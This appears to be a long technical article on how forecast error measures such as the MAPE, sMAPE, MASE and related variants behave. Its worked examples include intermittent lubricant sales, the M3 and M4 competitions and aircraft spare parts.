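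The geometric mean of the absolute percentage errors is less sensitive to extremes, but a single perfect forecast makes it zero. Davydenko and Fildes (2016) add in *Forecast Error Measures* that medians, trimming, caps and geometric means all still rely on errors divided by the actual value, so they can mislead whenever the improvement in a forecast is related to the level of sales.

### Which measures gave repeatable rankings

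In a 1992 experiment, Armstrong and Collopy tested several of these remedies by ranking forecasting methods on separate subsamples of the M-competition data. They compared 11 methods on five subsamples of 18 yearly series, and 13 methods on five subsamples of about 20 quarterly series.

Besides the RMSE and measures based on the APE, they tested the relative absolute error (RAE), which divides a method's error by the naive forecast's error for the same period. If the actual is 115, the method forecasts 120 and the naive forecast is 105, the RAE is 5 / 10 = 0.5. The RAE can also become extremely large when the naive forecast is nearly right. They therefore replaced RAEs below 0.01 with 0.01 and those above 10 with 10, but did not cap the percentage errors. For forecasts one period ahead, the limits affected about 2% of the yearly RAEs and 4% of the quarterly ones.

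The table shows how well the rankings from different subsamples agreed, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

| Measure | Average | 1 year ahead | 6 years ahead | 1 quarter ahead | 8 quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percent Better | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Median RAE | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Geometric mean RAE | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| MAPE | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
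| Median APE | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| RMSE | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.14 | −0.13 |

The median APE was unexpectedly less reliable than the MAPE. This may be because a median uses little of the information in a sample of 18 or 20 series, so methods of similar accuracy easily change places in the rankings. The MAPE's better score doesn't prove that it ranks methods correctly, because a measure that consistently favours methods with low forecasts will also produce rankings that agree with one another.

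Armstrong and Collopy tried to check how correct each measure's rankings were by comparing them with a consensus, the average of the rankings from all six measures on the full set of series. The MAPE, the median APE and the two RAE measures all had average correlations of about 0.9 with this consensus. The test is partly circular because each measure contributed to the consensus. Armstrong and Collopy also found that the choice of measure mattered less with more data, as the average correlation between the rankings from different measures rose from 0.34 with 18 yearly series to 0.68 with 90.

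They preferred the geometric mean RAE for adjusting a model's settings because it responds to small improvements. In their own work, they had found medians of little use for this. They recommended choosing between methods with the median RAE for a few series and the median APE for many. Fildes also recommended the median APE in 1992, according to *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*.

These recommendations apply to researchers comparing methods across many series. For a single series, Armstrong and Collopy advised choosing a measure related to the decision the forecast will support. Their example was inventory control, where losses come from the cost of extra stock and from missed sales, not from percentage errors.

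## Monthly lubricant sales: what happens when actual values are zero

An oil company sold a lubricant in large containers, and in most months it sold none. *Time series of counts*, a section of Rob Hyndman's forecasting textbook, gives three years of the sales figures from a consulting project. Hyndman also used them in a 2006 article for *Foresight*.

| | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul | Aug | Sep | Oct | Nov | Dec |
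|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Year 2 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Year 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the company makes its forecasts at the end of the second year and keeps the third as the holdout period. Eight of the twelve holdout months have no sales. Sales in the other four total six containers, so the average over the whole year is 0.5 a month.

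The naive forecast repeats December's sales, so it is zero for every month. The historical mean is 32 / 24 = 1.33 containers. A third method, which John Croston published in 1972 for products like this one, separately smooths the size of each sale (2, 1, 11, 2, 6, 3 and 7 containers) and the number of months since the previous sale (2, 2, 2, 5, 2, 1 and 6, counting the first from the start of the data). With α = 0.1, the smoothed averages at the end of the second year are 3.45 containers and 2.53 months, so Croston's method forecasts 3.45 / 2.53 = 1.36 containers a month.

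### Infinite and undefined errors

In January of the third year the company sold nothing. The historical mean was 1.33 containers too high, so its APE is 100 × 1.33 / 0, which is undefined. If sales had been 0.01 containers, the APE would have been 13,233%, and at 0.0001 it would have been about 1.3 million percent. Because the APE grows without limit as sales approach zero, forecasters call it infinite when sales are zero. One infinite APE makes the whole average infinite, so the MAPE is infinite for both the historical mean and Croston's method.

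The naive forecast for January was exactly right, but its APE is 0 / 0. This has no natural value, because the APE for positive sales, however small, is 100% if the forecast is zero and 0% if the forecast equals the sales. The naive forecast's MAPE is therefore undefined, even though the forecast was perfect in eight of the twelve months.

If the company updated the naive forecast every month, some APEs would be undefined and others infinite. Five of the eight months without sales follow another month without sales, so their APE is 0 / 0. The other three follow a month in which the company sold one container, so the forecast is 1 and the APE is infinite.

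*Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* applies four simple methods to lubricant sales, the Disney share returns and one series from a later forecasting competition. Most of the measures recommended for comparing forecasts across series gave infinite or undefined values in at least one case. Relative errors fail too, because they divide by the naive forecast's error, which is zero whenever two consecutive values are equal. Hyndman and Koehler argued that these series were not unusual.

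A product that often has no sales is very unlikely to have a usable MAPE. *Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) compared a Google forecasting model with classical methods on simulated data, including 800 series in which demand occurred in 30% of periods. The forecasts covered twelve periods, and the MAPE was undefined for all 800 series. It is defined only if demand occurs in all twelve periods, which has a probability of 0.3¹², or about one in two million.

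### Leaving out the zero months

Some forecasting software prints a MAPE for such products anyway. *Error measures* cites a 2006 article by Hoover about programs that average the percentage errors only over periods with positive demand. For the lubricant, that leaves April, May, August and October, with sales of 3, 1, 1 and 1.

A constant forecast of 1 has APEs of 66.7%, 0%, 0% and 0% in these months, so its MAPE is 16.7%. A forecast of 0.5, the true average for the year, has APEs of 83.3%, 50%, 50% and 50%, so its MAPE is 58.3%. A planner who chose the forecast with the lower MAPE would forecast twice the actual demand for the year.

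This is the opposite of the bias in the die example, where forecasting low reduced the MAPE. Once months with zero sales are excluded, a product sold in whole units sells at least one in every remaining month, so the constant forecast with the lowest MAPE can't be below 1, however rarely the product sells. If the Navy needed one unit of a part once in a hundred periods, a forecast of 1 every period would have a MAPE of 0% but predict a hundred times the actual demand.

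The forecasts for months without sales also no longer affect the MAPE. If the company forecast 1 container for each of the four months with sales and 50 for each of the other eight, the MAPE would still be 16.7%, but the forecasts for those eight months would be 400 containers too high in total. A help page from the software company John Galt, *Croston's Intermittent Model*, shows a MAPE of 75.05% for a sporadic sales series. A user would need to know how the program handles zeros before drawing any conclusion from a figure like that.

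### Adding a constant to the denominator

Another repair keeps every month but adds a small constant c to the actual value:

Padded APE = 100 × |y − f| / (y + c)

The table compares the two repairs for constant forecasts of the lubricant's third year.

| Forecast | Zero months left out | c = 1 | c = 0.1 | c = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 18.8% | 30.8% | 33.1% |
| 0.5 | 58.3% | 44.8% | 351% | 3,353% |
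| 1 | 16.7% | 70.8% | 672% | 6,672% |
| 1.33 | 38.9% | 96.5% | 901% | 8,902% |

A forecast of zero is the worst of the four forecasts when the software leaves out the zero months and the best when it adds a constant. Depending on the constant, the average error for the forecast of 0.5 can be 45% or 3,353%, and nothing in the data indicates which constant is right.

Padding can favor a bad forecast even when zeros are rare. Suppose a product sells 100 units in 99% of months and nothing in the rest. With c = 0.1, a forecast of 100 has an expected padded APE of 1,000%, all of it from the months without sales, while a forecast of zero has an expected padded APE of 99%.

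The result also depends on the unit of measurement, which percentages were supposed to avoid. If each container held 200 litres and the company recorded its sales in litres, the forecast of 0.5 containers would become 100 litres. With c still at 0.1, the forecast's average error would rise from 351% to about 66,700%.

*Improving the Accuracy of Global Forecasting Models using Time Series Data Augmentation* (2020) uses a padded denominator in the sMAPE for electricity data with values close to zero. Without padding, the sMAPE is 200% for any positive forecast when the actual value is zero. The padded version adds 0.1 to the sum of the forecast and the actual value, and uses 0.6 if the result is smaller. *Phorecaster365* (2026), a design for a pharmaceutical sales forecasting system, reports which results have an undefined denominator instead of silently replacing it with an arbitrary constant.

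### Scaling by past changes in sales

The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) avoids dividing by the sales of any single month. With n months of past data, and Q for the naive forecast's average error one month ahead,

MASE = MAE in the holdout period / Q

Q = (|y₂ − y₁| + |y₃ − y₂| + … + |yₙ − yₙ₋₁|) / (n − 1)

In the lubricant's first two years, the 23 absolute month-to-month changes add up to 58 containers, so Q = 58 / 23 = 2.52. If the forecast is zero for every month of the third year, the absolute errors total six containers. The MAE is then 6 / 12 = 0.50, and the MASE is 0.50 / 2.52 = 0.20, which matches Hyndman's figure in *Foresight*.

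| Forecast for every month of year 3 | MAE | MASE | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (naive forecast) | 0.50 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 (holdout mean) | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 1.33 (historical mean) | 1.11 | 0.44 | 1.20 |
| 1.36 (Croston's method) | 1.14 | 0.45 | 1.22 |

All the values are finite, but they are easy to misread. In the third year, the historical mean had more than twice the naive forecast's error, but its MASE of 0.44 could be taken to mean that it had less than half. The MASE compares errors in the third year with changes in the first two, when sales were much more erratic.

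The 11 containers sold in one June account for 22 of the 58 containers in the sum. If the company had sold 1 that month, Q would be 1.65 and the zero forecast's MASE would be 0.30, even though the forecast and the holdout sales would be the same. Kolassa and Schütz objected that two series with identical forecasts and demand in the holdout period can have different MASEs because their histories differ.

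The MASE also has no usable value if all the past values are the same, because it divides by Q, which is then zero. Hyndman and Koehler's lubricant sells often enough to avoid this, but many spare parts do not. If a part has a 1% chance of demand each month, independent of other months, the chance of no demand in two years is 0.99²⁴, or about 79%.

Even so, Hyndman and Koehler considered the MASE the best available measure, and recommended against every measure used in the M-competition and its successor, the M3-competition. *A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error* (2015) supports them with a statistical argument. The Diebold-Mariano test, the usual test of whether two methods are equally accurate, uses the average difference between the methods' errors and how much it varies. Errors scaled by the MASE's denominator meet the test's requirements, but several other measures do not.

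In a later blog post, *Errors on percentage errors*, Hyndman prefers the original MAPE to the sMAPE "when it makes sense", and offers the MASE as the alternative. The MAPE most obviously makes sense when the actual values are positive and well above zero. Hyndman also admits that the 2006 paper got the MAPE's asymmetry backwards when it stated that the MAPE penalizes forecasts that are too low more heavily than those that are too high.

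### Why a forecast of nothing wins

Forecasting zero gives a lower MAE (0.50) than forecasting the true average (0.67), because the MAE is lowest at the median, which is zero here. Business Forecasting's *Forecasting Performance Evaluation and Reporting* quotes Morlidge's warning that always forecasting zero is still probably wrong for planning stock.

The MASE, the WAPE and the average relative MAE also favour zero forecasts, since all three are built on the MAE. In the intermittent series that Ebrahim and colleagues simulated, average demand is 1.5 units. Always forecasting 1.5 has an expected absolute error of about 2.1 units, compared with 1.5 units for always forecasting zero. Ebrahim and colleagues included the zero forecast as a benchmark and found that Google's model had no advantage over simple benchmarks on these series.

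Squared errors favour the mean, so a forecast of 0.5 has the lowest RMSE in the lubricant table. According to *Feature-based intermittent demand forecast combinations* (2022), the M5 competition, where much of the demand was intermittent, used a scaled version called the RMSSE. It divides the RMSE by the root mean square of past changes in sales, which is 4.23 containers here. The RMSSE is 0.20 for a forecast of 0.5 and 0.24 for a forecast of zero.

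But nobody could have known that average sales would fall to 0.5. Of the forecasts the company could have made from its first two years of data, the zero forecast also has a lower RMSE than the historical mean and Croston's method, which can happen when demand is falling and there are only twelve months to compare.

### Measuring what happens to the stock

*Foresight* published a group of articles on these problems in 2006. Hoover criticised the software, Hyndman proposed the MASE, and two other articles questioned whether a forecast's average error was the right thing to measure.

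Boylan and Syntetos (2006), in *Accuracy and accuracy-implication metrics for intermittent demand*, distinguish a forecast's errors from its consequences for stock and customer service, and consider both worth measuring. A company should choose an error measure based on its inventory rules and whether it is judging one product or many.

The lubricant example shows why the consequences of forecast errors matter. Suppose the company restocks to a fixed level at the start of each month, and customers who can't get a container buy elsewhere.

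| Containers at start of month | Containers sold in year 3, out of 6 | Average left at end of month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 5 | 1.58 |
| 3 | 6 | 2.50 |

The zero forecast has the lowest MAE, but a seller who stocked to that forecast would lose every sale. The best stock level depends on what it costs to keep an unsold container and what a lost sale costs, and neither the MAE nor the MASE includes these costs.

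In *Forecast Accuracy Metrics for Intermittent Demands* (2006), Thomas Willemain proposed checking the whole forecast distribution. The forecaster gives a probability for each level of demand, and a chi-square statistic compares the expected number of periods at each level with the actual number. A simple forecast distribution for the lubricant would use the frequency of each level in the first two years.

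| Monthly sales | Months in years 1 and 2 | Expected months in year 3 | Actual months in year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | 8.5 | 8 |
| 1 to 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 or more | 3 | 1.5 | 0 |

Chi-square = 0.5² / 8.5 + 2² / 2 + 1.5² / 1.5 = 3.53

If the probabilities were right, chance would produce a value at least this large about 17% of the time, so there is little evidence against them. The test is crude with so few months, and a company would do better to pool many products. Unlike the MAE, it doesn't favor a forecast of zero. A forecaster who assigned a 100% probability to zero sales would get an infinite chi-square, because four months had sales that the forecast ruled out.

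The choice of error measure can change which forecasting method looks best. Teunter and Duncan (2006), in *Forecasting intermittent demand*, concluded that the usual error measures for individual periods were unsuitable for Royal Air Force spare parts. By MAE and RMSE, forecasting zero beat exponential smoothing, which beat Croston's method. But when they compared each method's target service level with the level it achieved, Croston's method was among the best.

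### Scoring against the underlying mean

Prestwich, Rossi and colleagues (2013), in *Mean-Based Error Measures for Intermittent Demand Forecasting*, kept the error measures but changed what they compare the forecast with. If a part has a 20% chance of selling one unit each month, average demand is 0.2. A forecast of 0.2 is never exactly right, because actual demand is always 0 or 1, but it is the correct estimate of the average. They therefore replaced each month's actual demand with the mean of the process that generates it:

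Mean-based APE = 100 × |mean − f| / mean

This measure is defined in months without sales, as long as the mean is above zero. A forecast of zero always has an error of 100%.

They assumed that a good measure should rank a variant of Croston's method first, exponential smoothing second and the zero forecast last. They then simulated 100,000 periods for several kinds of demand. The table gives their results for demand that occurs in 20% of periods and is nearly always one unit.

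| Measure | Croston variant | Exponential smoothing | Always zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 0.318 | 0.321 | 0.201 |
| Mean squared error | 0.163 | 0.169 | 0.202 |
| MAPE without zero periods | 80.1% | 79.8% | 100% |
| Mean-based MAE | 0.032 | 0.074 | 0.201 |
| Mean-based MAPE | 16.0% | 36.9% | 100% |

The MAE ranks the zero forecast first. Leaving out the zero periods puts exponential smoothing slightly ahead of Croston. A more serious problem, not shown in the table, is that a constant forecast of 1 would then have an error close to 0%, even though it is five times average demand. The mean squared error and both mean-based measures give the expected ranking.

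The mean squared error failed the ranking test when demand came in streaks. In that simulation, demand was always 0 or 1 and had a 70% chance of staying the same from one period to the next. Exponential smoothing had a lower mean squared error than the Croston variant, 0.245 against 0.264. Prestwich and colleagues counted this ranking as wrong, and concluded that no existing measure of the size of errors was reliable for intermittent demand.

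It looks more like a correct result. The chance of demand is 70% after a period with demand and 30% after a period without. Forecasting 0.7 in the first case and 0.3 in the second gives a mean squared error of 0.21, whereas a constant forecast of 0.5 gives 0.25. But the mean-based measures compared every forecast with the long-run mean of about 0.5, so they treated the constant forecast as perfect and counted the 0.7 and 0.3 forecasts as errors. A mean that changed with the latest demand would avoid this, but the simulation used a fixed one.

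With real sales, the evaluator also has to estimate the mean. Prestwich and colleagues suggest a moving average, a regression or the average of the whole series. For the lubricant, the average is 0.5 over the third year and 1.06 over all three. A forecast of 1 has a mean-based APE of 100% with the first average and 5% with the second. The evaluator's estimate of the mean is much like a forecast, and the forecasting method that comes closest to it will have the lowest error.

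### Spare parts for aircraft

*Drawbacks of Demand Accuracy Assessment Models* (Larin, 2025) studies parts that a maintenance company used to repair damage found during major overhauls of Airbus A320s. Each part had fewer than 30 transactions in two years. Delivery could take six months or more, and Larin reports that a grounded aircraft can cost more than $15,000 a day. Larin forecast three months of demand with four methods, then raised all the forecasts by 25% to see how the accuracy measures would change.

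| Method | MAPE | MAPE after increase | Parts available | Parts available after increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croston | 103% | 130% | 77% | 80% |
| Variant of Croston | 84% | 96% | 27% | 38% |
| Resampling past demand | 81% | 93% | 30% | 38% |
| Exponential smoothing | 253% | 331% | 44% | 59% |

With the method that had the lowest MAPE, the needed parts were in stock only 30% of the time. With Croston's method, they were in stock 77% of the time, but its MAPE was 103%, worse than the 100% the company would get by forecasting zero for every part. Raising the forecasts worsened the MAPE and improved availability for all four methods.

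Larin's printed formula for availability counts shortages, but Larin treats the result as availability in the text, and it rises with the forecasts as availability should. The MAPEs are all finite, so either the company used every part during the test or Larin left out parts with no demand. Larin names zero consumption as a limitation of the MAPE.

The results for the MASE are harder to accept. Larin also reports the MAE divided by average demand, which nearly matches the MASE for every method before the increase. For exponential smoothing, the MASE is 4.46 and the other measure is 447%. After the increase, the MASE rises to 6.69 while the other measure falls to 328%. Neither denominator depends on the forecast, so for any one part the two measures should rise or fall together. Averaging over different parts could in principle move them in opposite directions, but their close match before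 the increase makes a calculation error more likely.

Availability alone can't replace the error measures, because a company can always improve it by ordering more. Larin cites an estimate that airlines hold about $50 billion of spare parts and use only a quarter of them in operations. To decide whether the extra 25% was worthwhile, the maintenance company would have to compare the cost of the additional parts with the cost of the days its customers' aircraft would otherwise spend on the ground.

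## The M3-competition: the attempt to make the percentage symmetric

Long before anyone proposed the MASE, Scott Armstrong suggested a smaller change to the percentage error. In a 1985 forecasting textbook he pointed out that the MAPE favours estimates below the actual value, and proposed an "adjusted MAPE" that divides each error by the average of the actual and the forecast:

Adjusted APE = 100 × |y − f| / [(y + f) / 2] = 200 × |y − f| / (y + f)

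Spyros Makridakis complained in 1993 that swapping the actual and the forecast changes the APE. If the actual is 100 and the forecast is 150, the APE is 50%, but if they are swapped, it is 33%. Dividing the error by their average, 125, gives 40% both ways. Makridakis called his version the symmetric MAPE, or sMAPE. He didn't credit Armstrong, according to Rob Hyndman's history of the measure on R-bloggers.

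The sMAPE became widely known through the M3-competition, whose results Makridakis and Hibon published in 2000. According to the University of Nicosia's web page *M3 competition*, the organizers wanted to repeat and extend the earlier competitions with more methods, more series (3,003 in all) and more participants, particularly neural network researchers. The organizers used the sMAPE as a primary measure, where the M-competition had used the MAPE.

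### Five published formulas

Later writers altered Armstrong's formula slightly, and several of them gave the wrong range for it. The table follows Hyndman's account.

| Source | Score for one forecast | Range stated | True range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong (1985) | 200 × \|y − f\| / (y + f) | 0 to 200 | no limit in either direction |
| Flores (1986) | 100 × \|y − f\| / (y + f) | at most 100 | no limit in either direction |
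| Makridakis (1993) | 200 × \|y − f\| / \|y + f\| | not given | 0 upwards, no limit |
| Makridakis and Hibon (2000) | 200 × \|y − f\| / (y + f) | −200 to 200 | no limit in either direction |
| Chen and Yang (2004) | 2 × \|y − f\| / (\|y\| + \|f\|) | at most 2 | 0 to 2 |

If actuals and forecasts are never negative, the formulas agree apart from the multiplier, and a score lies between 0% and 200%. All the actual values in the M3-competition were positive, but some forecasts were negative. If the actual is 10, a forecast of −5 scores 200 × 15 / 5 = 600% on the M3 formula, and a forecast of −15 scores 200 × 25 / (−5) = −1,000%. The second forecast is worse, but it would lower a method's average. Chen and Yang's formula gives both forecasts the maximum score, and Hyndman considers it the most sensible of the five.

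It is unclear which formula the organizers used. Hyndman could not reproduce the published results with any of the formulas. For the Theta method, the competition's most successful entry, the published sMAPE was 13.01%, but the formula with absolute values gives 12.76% on the submitted forecasts.

Hyndman describes the literature on the subject as "littered with errors", including his own 2006 paper with Koehler. The software library permetrics offers four variants because the published definitions conflict, but its documentation page, *SMAPE*, mistakenly says that Armstrong's formula included absolute values.

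### Symmetric for ratios, not for units

Goodwin and Lawton objected to the name in *On the asymmetry of the symmetric mean absolute percentage error* (1999), a year before the M3 results came out. If the actual value is 100, forecasts of 110 and 90 both miss by 10 units. The MAPE is 10% for both forecasts, but the sMAPE differs between them. The table extends their example to larger misses.

| Forecast for an actual of 100 | APE | sMAPE |
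|---|---|---|
| 110 | 10% | 20 / 210 = 9.5% |
| 90 | 10% | 20 / 190 = 10.5% |
| 150 | 50% | 40% |
| 50 | 50% | 66.7% |
| 200 | 100% | 66.7% |
| 0 | 100% | 200% |
| 1,000 | 900% | 163.6% |

A forecast that is too high increases its own divisor, so it gets a lower score than one that is too low by the same amount. Anne Koehler made the same point in 2001 in *The asymmetry of the sAPE measure and other comments on the M3-competition*, apparently without knowing of Goodwin and Lawton's article. The sAPE is the symmetric APE, the score for a single forecast.

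The symmetry that the sMAPE does have concerns ratios. Forecasts of 200 and 50 are twice and half the actual, and both score 66.7%. For positive values, the score depends only on the logarithm of the ratio that Tofallis later recommended:

sMAPE for one forecast = 200 × tanh(|ln(f / y)| / 2)

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1, so the score is close to 100 times the size of the log ratio for small errors and approaches 200 for large ones.

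*A Framework for Evaluating Epidemic Forecasts* (2017) concludes that the sMAPE is "significantly biased toward the large forecasts". That is right for a known actual, as the table shows, but a forecaster has to choose before the actual is known. For a die roll, the constant forecast with the lowest expected sMAPE is 4, slightly above the true average of 3.5. Its expected sMAPE is 46.2%, compared with 47.1% for 3.5. For the lognormal product with average sales of 100 and s = 0.5, the log ratio is spread evenly around the median, so the best forecast is the median, 88. That is closer to the mean than 69, the forecast that minimizes the expected MAPE, but still 12% too low.

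The sMAPE penalizes low forecasts more than high ones, and Hewamalage and colleagues note that this could suit fields in which forecasting too low does more harm. Hyndman thinks that whether symmetry matters depends entirely on the problem. But people may choose the sMAPE because they wrongly believe it treats equal misses equally. *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023) states that it does, and recommends it where surpluses and shortages are equally costly, as in some inventories. If actual demand is 100 units, the sMAPE scores a surplus of 50 at 40% and a shortage of 50 at 66.7%.

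Few companies seem to have used the sMAPE. In *best mape formula to use for forecasting* (2018), a demand-planning adviser tells a reader that he knows of no company that uses it. He objects that managers want to know how far a forecast was from the actual, not from the average of the actual and the forecast. He also says that no forecasting book discusses the sMAPE, but Armstrong introduced his version in one.

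### Whether it changed the M3 rankings

Chen, Twycross and Garibaldi, in *A new accuracy measure based on bounded relative error* (2017), calculated both measures for 22 of the competition's methods and the naive forecast. They used the first six periods of each forecast, which were available for every method on all 3,003 series. The table shows the methods that ranked highest and some of those whose rank changed most.

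| Method | MAPE | Rank | sMAPE | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastX (commercial software) | 14.81% | 1 | 11.72% | joint 2 |
| Theta | 14.85% | 2 | 11.49% | 1 |
| Auto-ANN (neural network) | 15.15% | 3 | 12.47% | joint 10 |
| Theta-sm (a variant of Theta) | 15.37% | 5 | 12.80% | 15 |
| Damped-trend smoothing | 15.85% | 10 | 12.05% | 5 |

So which method came first depended on the measure, though ForecastX's lead on the MAPE is only 0.04 percentage points. The same is true over the full forecasts, which run to 18 months for monthly series. ForecastX has the lower MAPE, 17.35% against Theta's 17.42%, but Theta has the lower sMAPE.

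The effect was larger further down the rankings. The neural network looks like one of the best entries on the MAPE but an average one on the sMAPE, which matters because the competition had set out to attract neural-network researchers.

Most of the disagreement comes from a small number of extreme errors. The rank correlation between the two measures was 0.841, and it rose to 0.950 when Chen and colleagues applied a 3% trim to the errors. Theta then came first on both measures, followed by ForecastPro, another commercial program, and ForecastX. The sMAPE's upper limit appears to have affected the M3 rankings more than its treatment of high and low forecasts.

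The limit is an advantage when actual values vary a lot in size. Chen and colleagues built an example from ten actual values growing from 2 to 144. One set of forecasts is 20% too high throughout. The other has the same ten errors in units, but in reverse order, so the largest error, 28.8 units, falls on the actual value of 2. If these forecasts are also all too high, the MAPE rises from 20% to 239% and the sMAPE from 18% to 54%.

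The same limit can hide a large error. *Time Series Forecasting via Learning Convolutionally Low-Rank Models* (2021) gives the example of two actuals of 1, with forecasts of 10 and 1. The sMAPE is 81.8%, while the RMSE divided by the average actual is 636%. Raising the forecast of 10 to 100 would increase the sMAPE only to 98%.

The next competition in the series reduced the measure's influence. *The M4 Competition* compared 61 methods on 100,000 series. Its overall score gave equal weight to the sMAPE and the MASE, after dividing each by the result of a seasonally adjusted naive forecast:

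Score = ½ × (sMAPE / benchmark's sMAPE + MASE / benchmark's MASE)

If the benchmark has an sMAPE of 15% and a MASE of 2, a method with 12% and 1.5 scores ½ × (0.8 + 0.75) = 0.775. The division puts the two measures on the same scale, but the result keeps the faults of both. *Echo State Networks for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) points out that the organizers had prepared the M4 data to contain no negative, zero or near-zero values, so the distortion that such values cause could do little harm there.

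### The same score for every forecast

With an actual of zero, every positive forecast scores 200%, because the forecast cancels out of the formula:

200 × |0 − f| / (0 + f) = 200

If the forecast is also zero, the formula gives 0 / 0, so the value has to be defined separately. The organizers of a 2017 contest in forecasting daily visits to web articles set the sMAPE to 0 in this case, according to the rules reprinted in *DSGym* (2026), a collection of tests for data-science software.

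That rule makes it worth rounding small forecasts down to 0. Suppose an article has a 75% chance of getting no visits on a given day. A forecast of 0 scores 0% on days with no visits and 200% on the rest, so its expected sMAPE is 50%. A forecast of 0.3 scores 200% on the days with no visits, so its expected sMAPE is at least 150%.

*The Symmetric Mean Absolute Percentage Error* (Kolassa, 2026) collects properties like this. If demand is intermittent enough, the forecast with the best sMAPE is zero. This is always the case when more than half the periods have no sales, because if p is the share of periods without sales, a forecast of zero scores 200% × (1 − p), while any positive forecast scores at least 200% × p.

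Kolassa also shows that when the actual values are counts, the best forecast is always a whole number. Between two neighbouring whole numbers, raising the forecast moves it away from the smaller outcomes and towards the larger ones. As the forecast rises, the penalty for moving away from the smaller outcomes shrinks faster than the reward for approaching the larger ones. The expected score therefore can't fall and then rise between the two whole numbers, so it is lowest at one of them.

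Averages are rarely whole numbers, so this causes problems when a company adds up its forecasts. Suppose a shop has 1,000 similar products whose weekly sales follow a Poisson distribution, and for each product it chooses the forecast with the lowest expected sMAPE.

| Average sales per product | Best forecast for sMAPE | Total forecast | Expected total sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 700 |
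| 1.2 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| 1.4 | 2 | 2,000 | 1,400 |

A small rise in average sales, from 1.2 to 1.4 units, doubles the order. Minimizing the MAE also gives whole-number forecasts, because the median of a count is usually a whole number, but the best forecast would be 1 in all three rows. A forecast of zero gives the lowest sMAPE until average sales reach about 0.76 units, when 47% of weeks have no sales.

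Kolassa concludes that the sMAPE is "either unnecessary or dangerous" and that nobody should use it. It is unnecessary when the actual values are well above zero and the errors are modest, because it then differs little from the MAPE, which is easier to explain. The danger arises when the actual values are close to zero. The MAPE would fail visibly there, but the sMAPE returns a finite number, which a planner may take as a sign that nothing is wrong.

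Hyndman reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. He sees little reason to calculate the sMAPE except to compare a new method with the published M3 results. Even that comparison doesn't require the sMAPE, because the submitted forecasts are publicly available and anyone can score them with a different measure.

### An angle instead of a ratio

Kim and Kim (2016), in *A new metric of absolute percentage error for intermittent demand forecasts*, proposed the arctangent measure that did badly when Vanegas Arias and colleagues fitted forecasts by it. Kim and Kim imagine a right-angled triangle with the actual as its base and the error as its height. The APE is the slope of the third side, and they measure the angle of that slope:

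Score for one forecast = arctan(|y − f| / y)

In radians, the upper limit of 90 degrees is π/2, or about 1.57. An APE of 10% becomes 0.10, one of 100% becomes 0.79 and one of 1,000% becomes 1.47. Kim and Kim argue that this preserves the idea behind the MAPE while limiting the influence of outliers "in a fundamental manner". Unlike trimming or capping, it doesn't require anyone to choose a cut-off. Equal misses above and below the same actual value also get equal scores, which they don't under the sMAPE.

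Hewamalage and colleagues say that the measure keeps the intuitive interpretation of a percentage. This is true of small errors, but a manager couldn't tell without a calculation that 0.79 means an error as large as the actual sales. Actual values of zero also remain a problem, because any positive forecast then scores 1.57 regardless of its size, and a perfect forecast of zero still gives 0 / 0.

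Chen and colleagues keep the score between 0 and 1 by dividing the size of a forecast's error by the sum of that error and a benchmark forecast's error for the same period. The score can handle an actual of zero, and it counts high and low misses equally. But if the benchmark is exactly right, any other forecast scores 1, however close it is. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and suggest that it may not matter for most real data. It would matter for the lubricant, where a naive forecast updated every month is exactly right in five of the twelve holdout months.

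### A floor under the denominator

The other repair prevents the sMAPE's denominator from becoming very small. *Recurrent Neural Networks for Time Series Forecasting* (2019) adopts a version that Suilin proposed in 2017, because three of its data sets, including one of visits to Wikipedia pages, contain zeros that badly distort the ordinary sMAPE. Hewamalage and colleagues write it as

Score for one forecast = 200 × |y − f| / max(|y| + |f| + ε, 0.5 + ε)

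with ε = 0.1. This is the padded denominator of the electricity study in the previous section, with its minimum of 0.6. With an actual of zero, a forecast of 0.01 now scores 3.3% instead of 200%, so a near miss gets credit for being near. The floor is still in use for product demand, for instance in *Designing a double deep reinforcement learning selection tool for resilient demand prediction* (2026).

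This formula has two versions. The 2019 and 2026 papers start from an sMAPE that divides by half the sum of the actual and the forecast, then replace that whole denominator with the one above. Applied as written, this makes every score half what Hewamalage and colleagues' formula gives.

Its abbreviation, msMAPE, for "modified sMAPE", doesn't identify it either. Chen and colleagues use the same abbreviation for a measure that Chen and Yang proposed in 2004, which adds a term to the denominator. *Sparse-Proof sMAPE* (Smyl, 2025) introduces a third msMAPE, for both intermittent series and series with large values, provided that no actual or forecast is negative. Smyl's aim is close to Suilin's, but the shared abbreviation is weak evidence that their formulas are the same.

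Smyl's article appeared in a special feature in *Foresight*, with Hyndman's history and a commentary by Kolassa. In the commentary, *Know Your Errors!*, Kolassa (2025) called for forecasters to use simulation to learn how an error measure behaves in a variety of situations. A full simulation would cover many kinds of demand, but even the lubricant's third year is informative. In the table, a perfect forecast of zero scores 0 on every measure.

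| Forecast for every month | sMAPE | Suilin's version | Arctangent version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.7% | 61.6% | 0.26 |
| 0.1 | 189.8% | 74.8% | 1.29 |
| 0.5 (holdout mean) | 161.9% | 138.3% | 1.22 |
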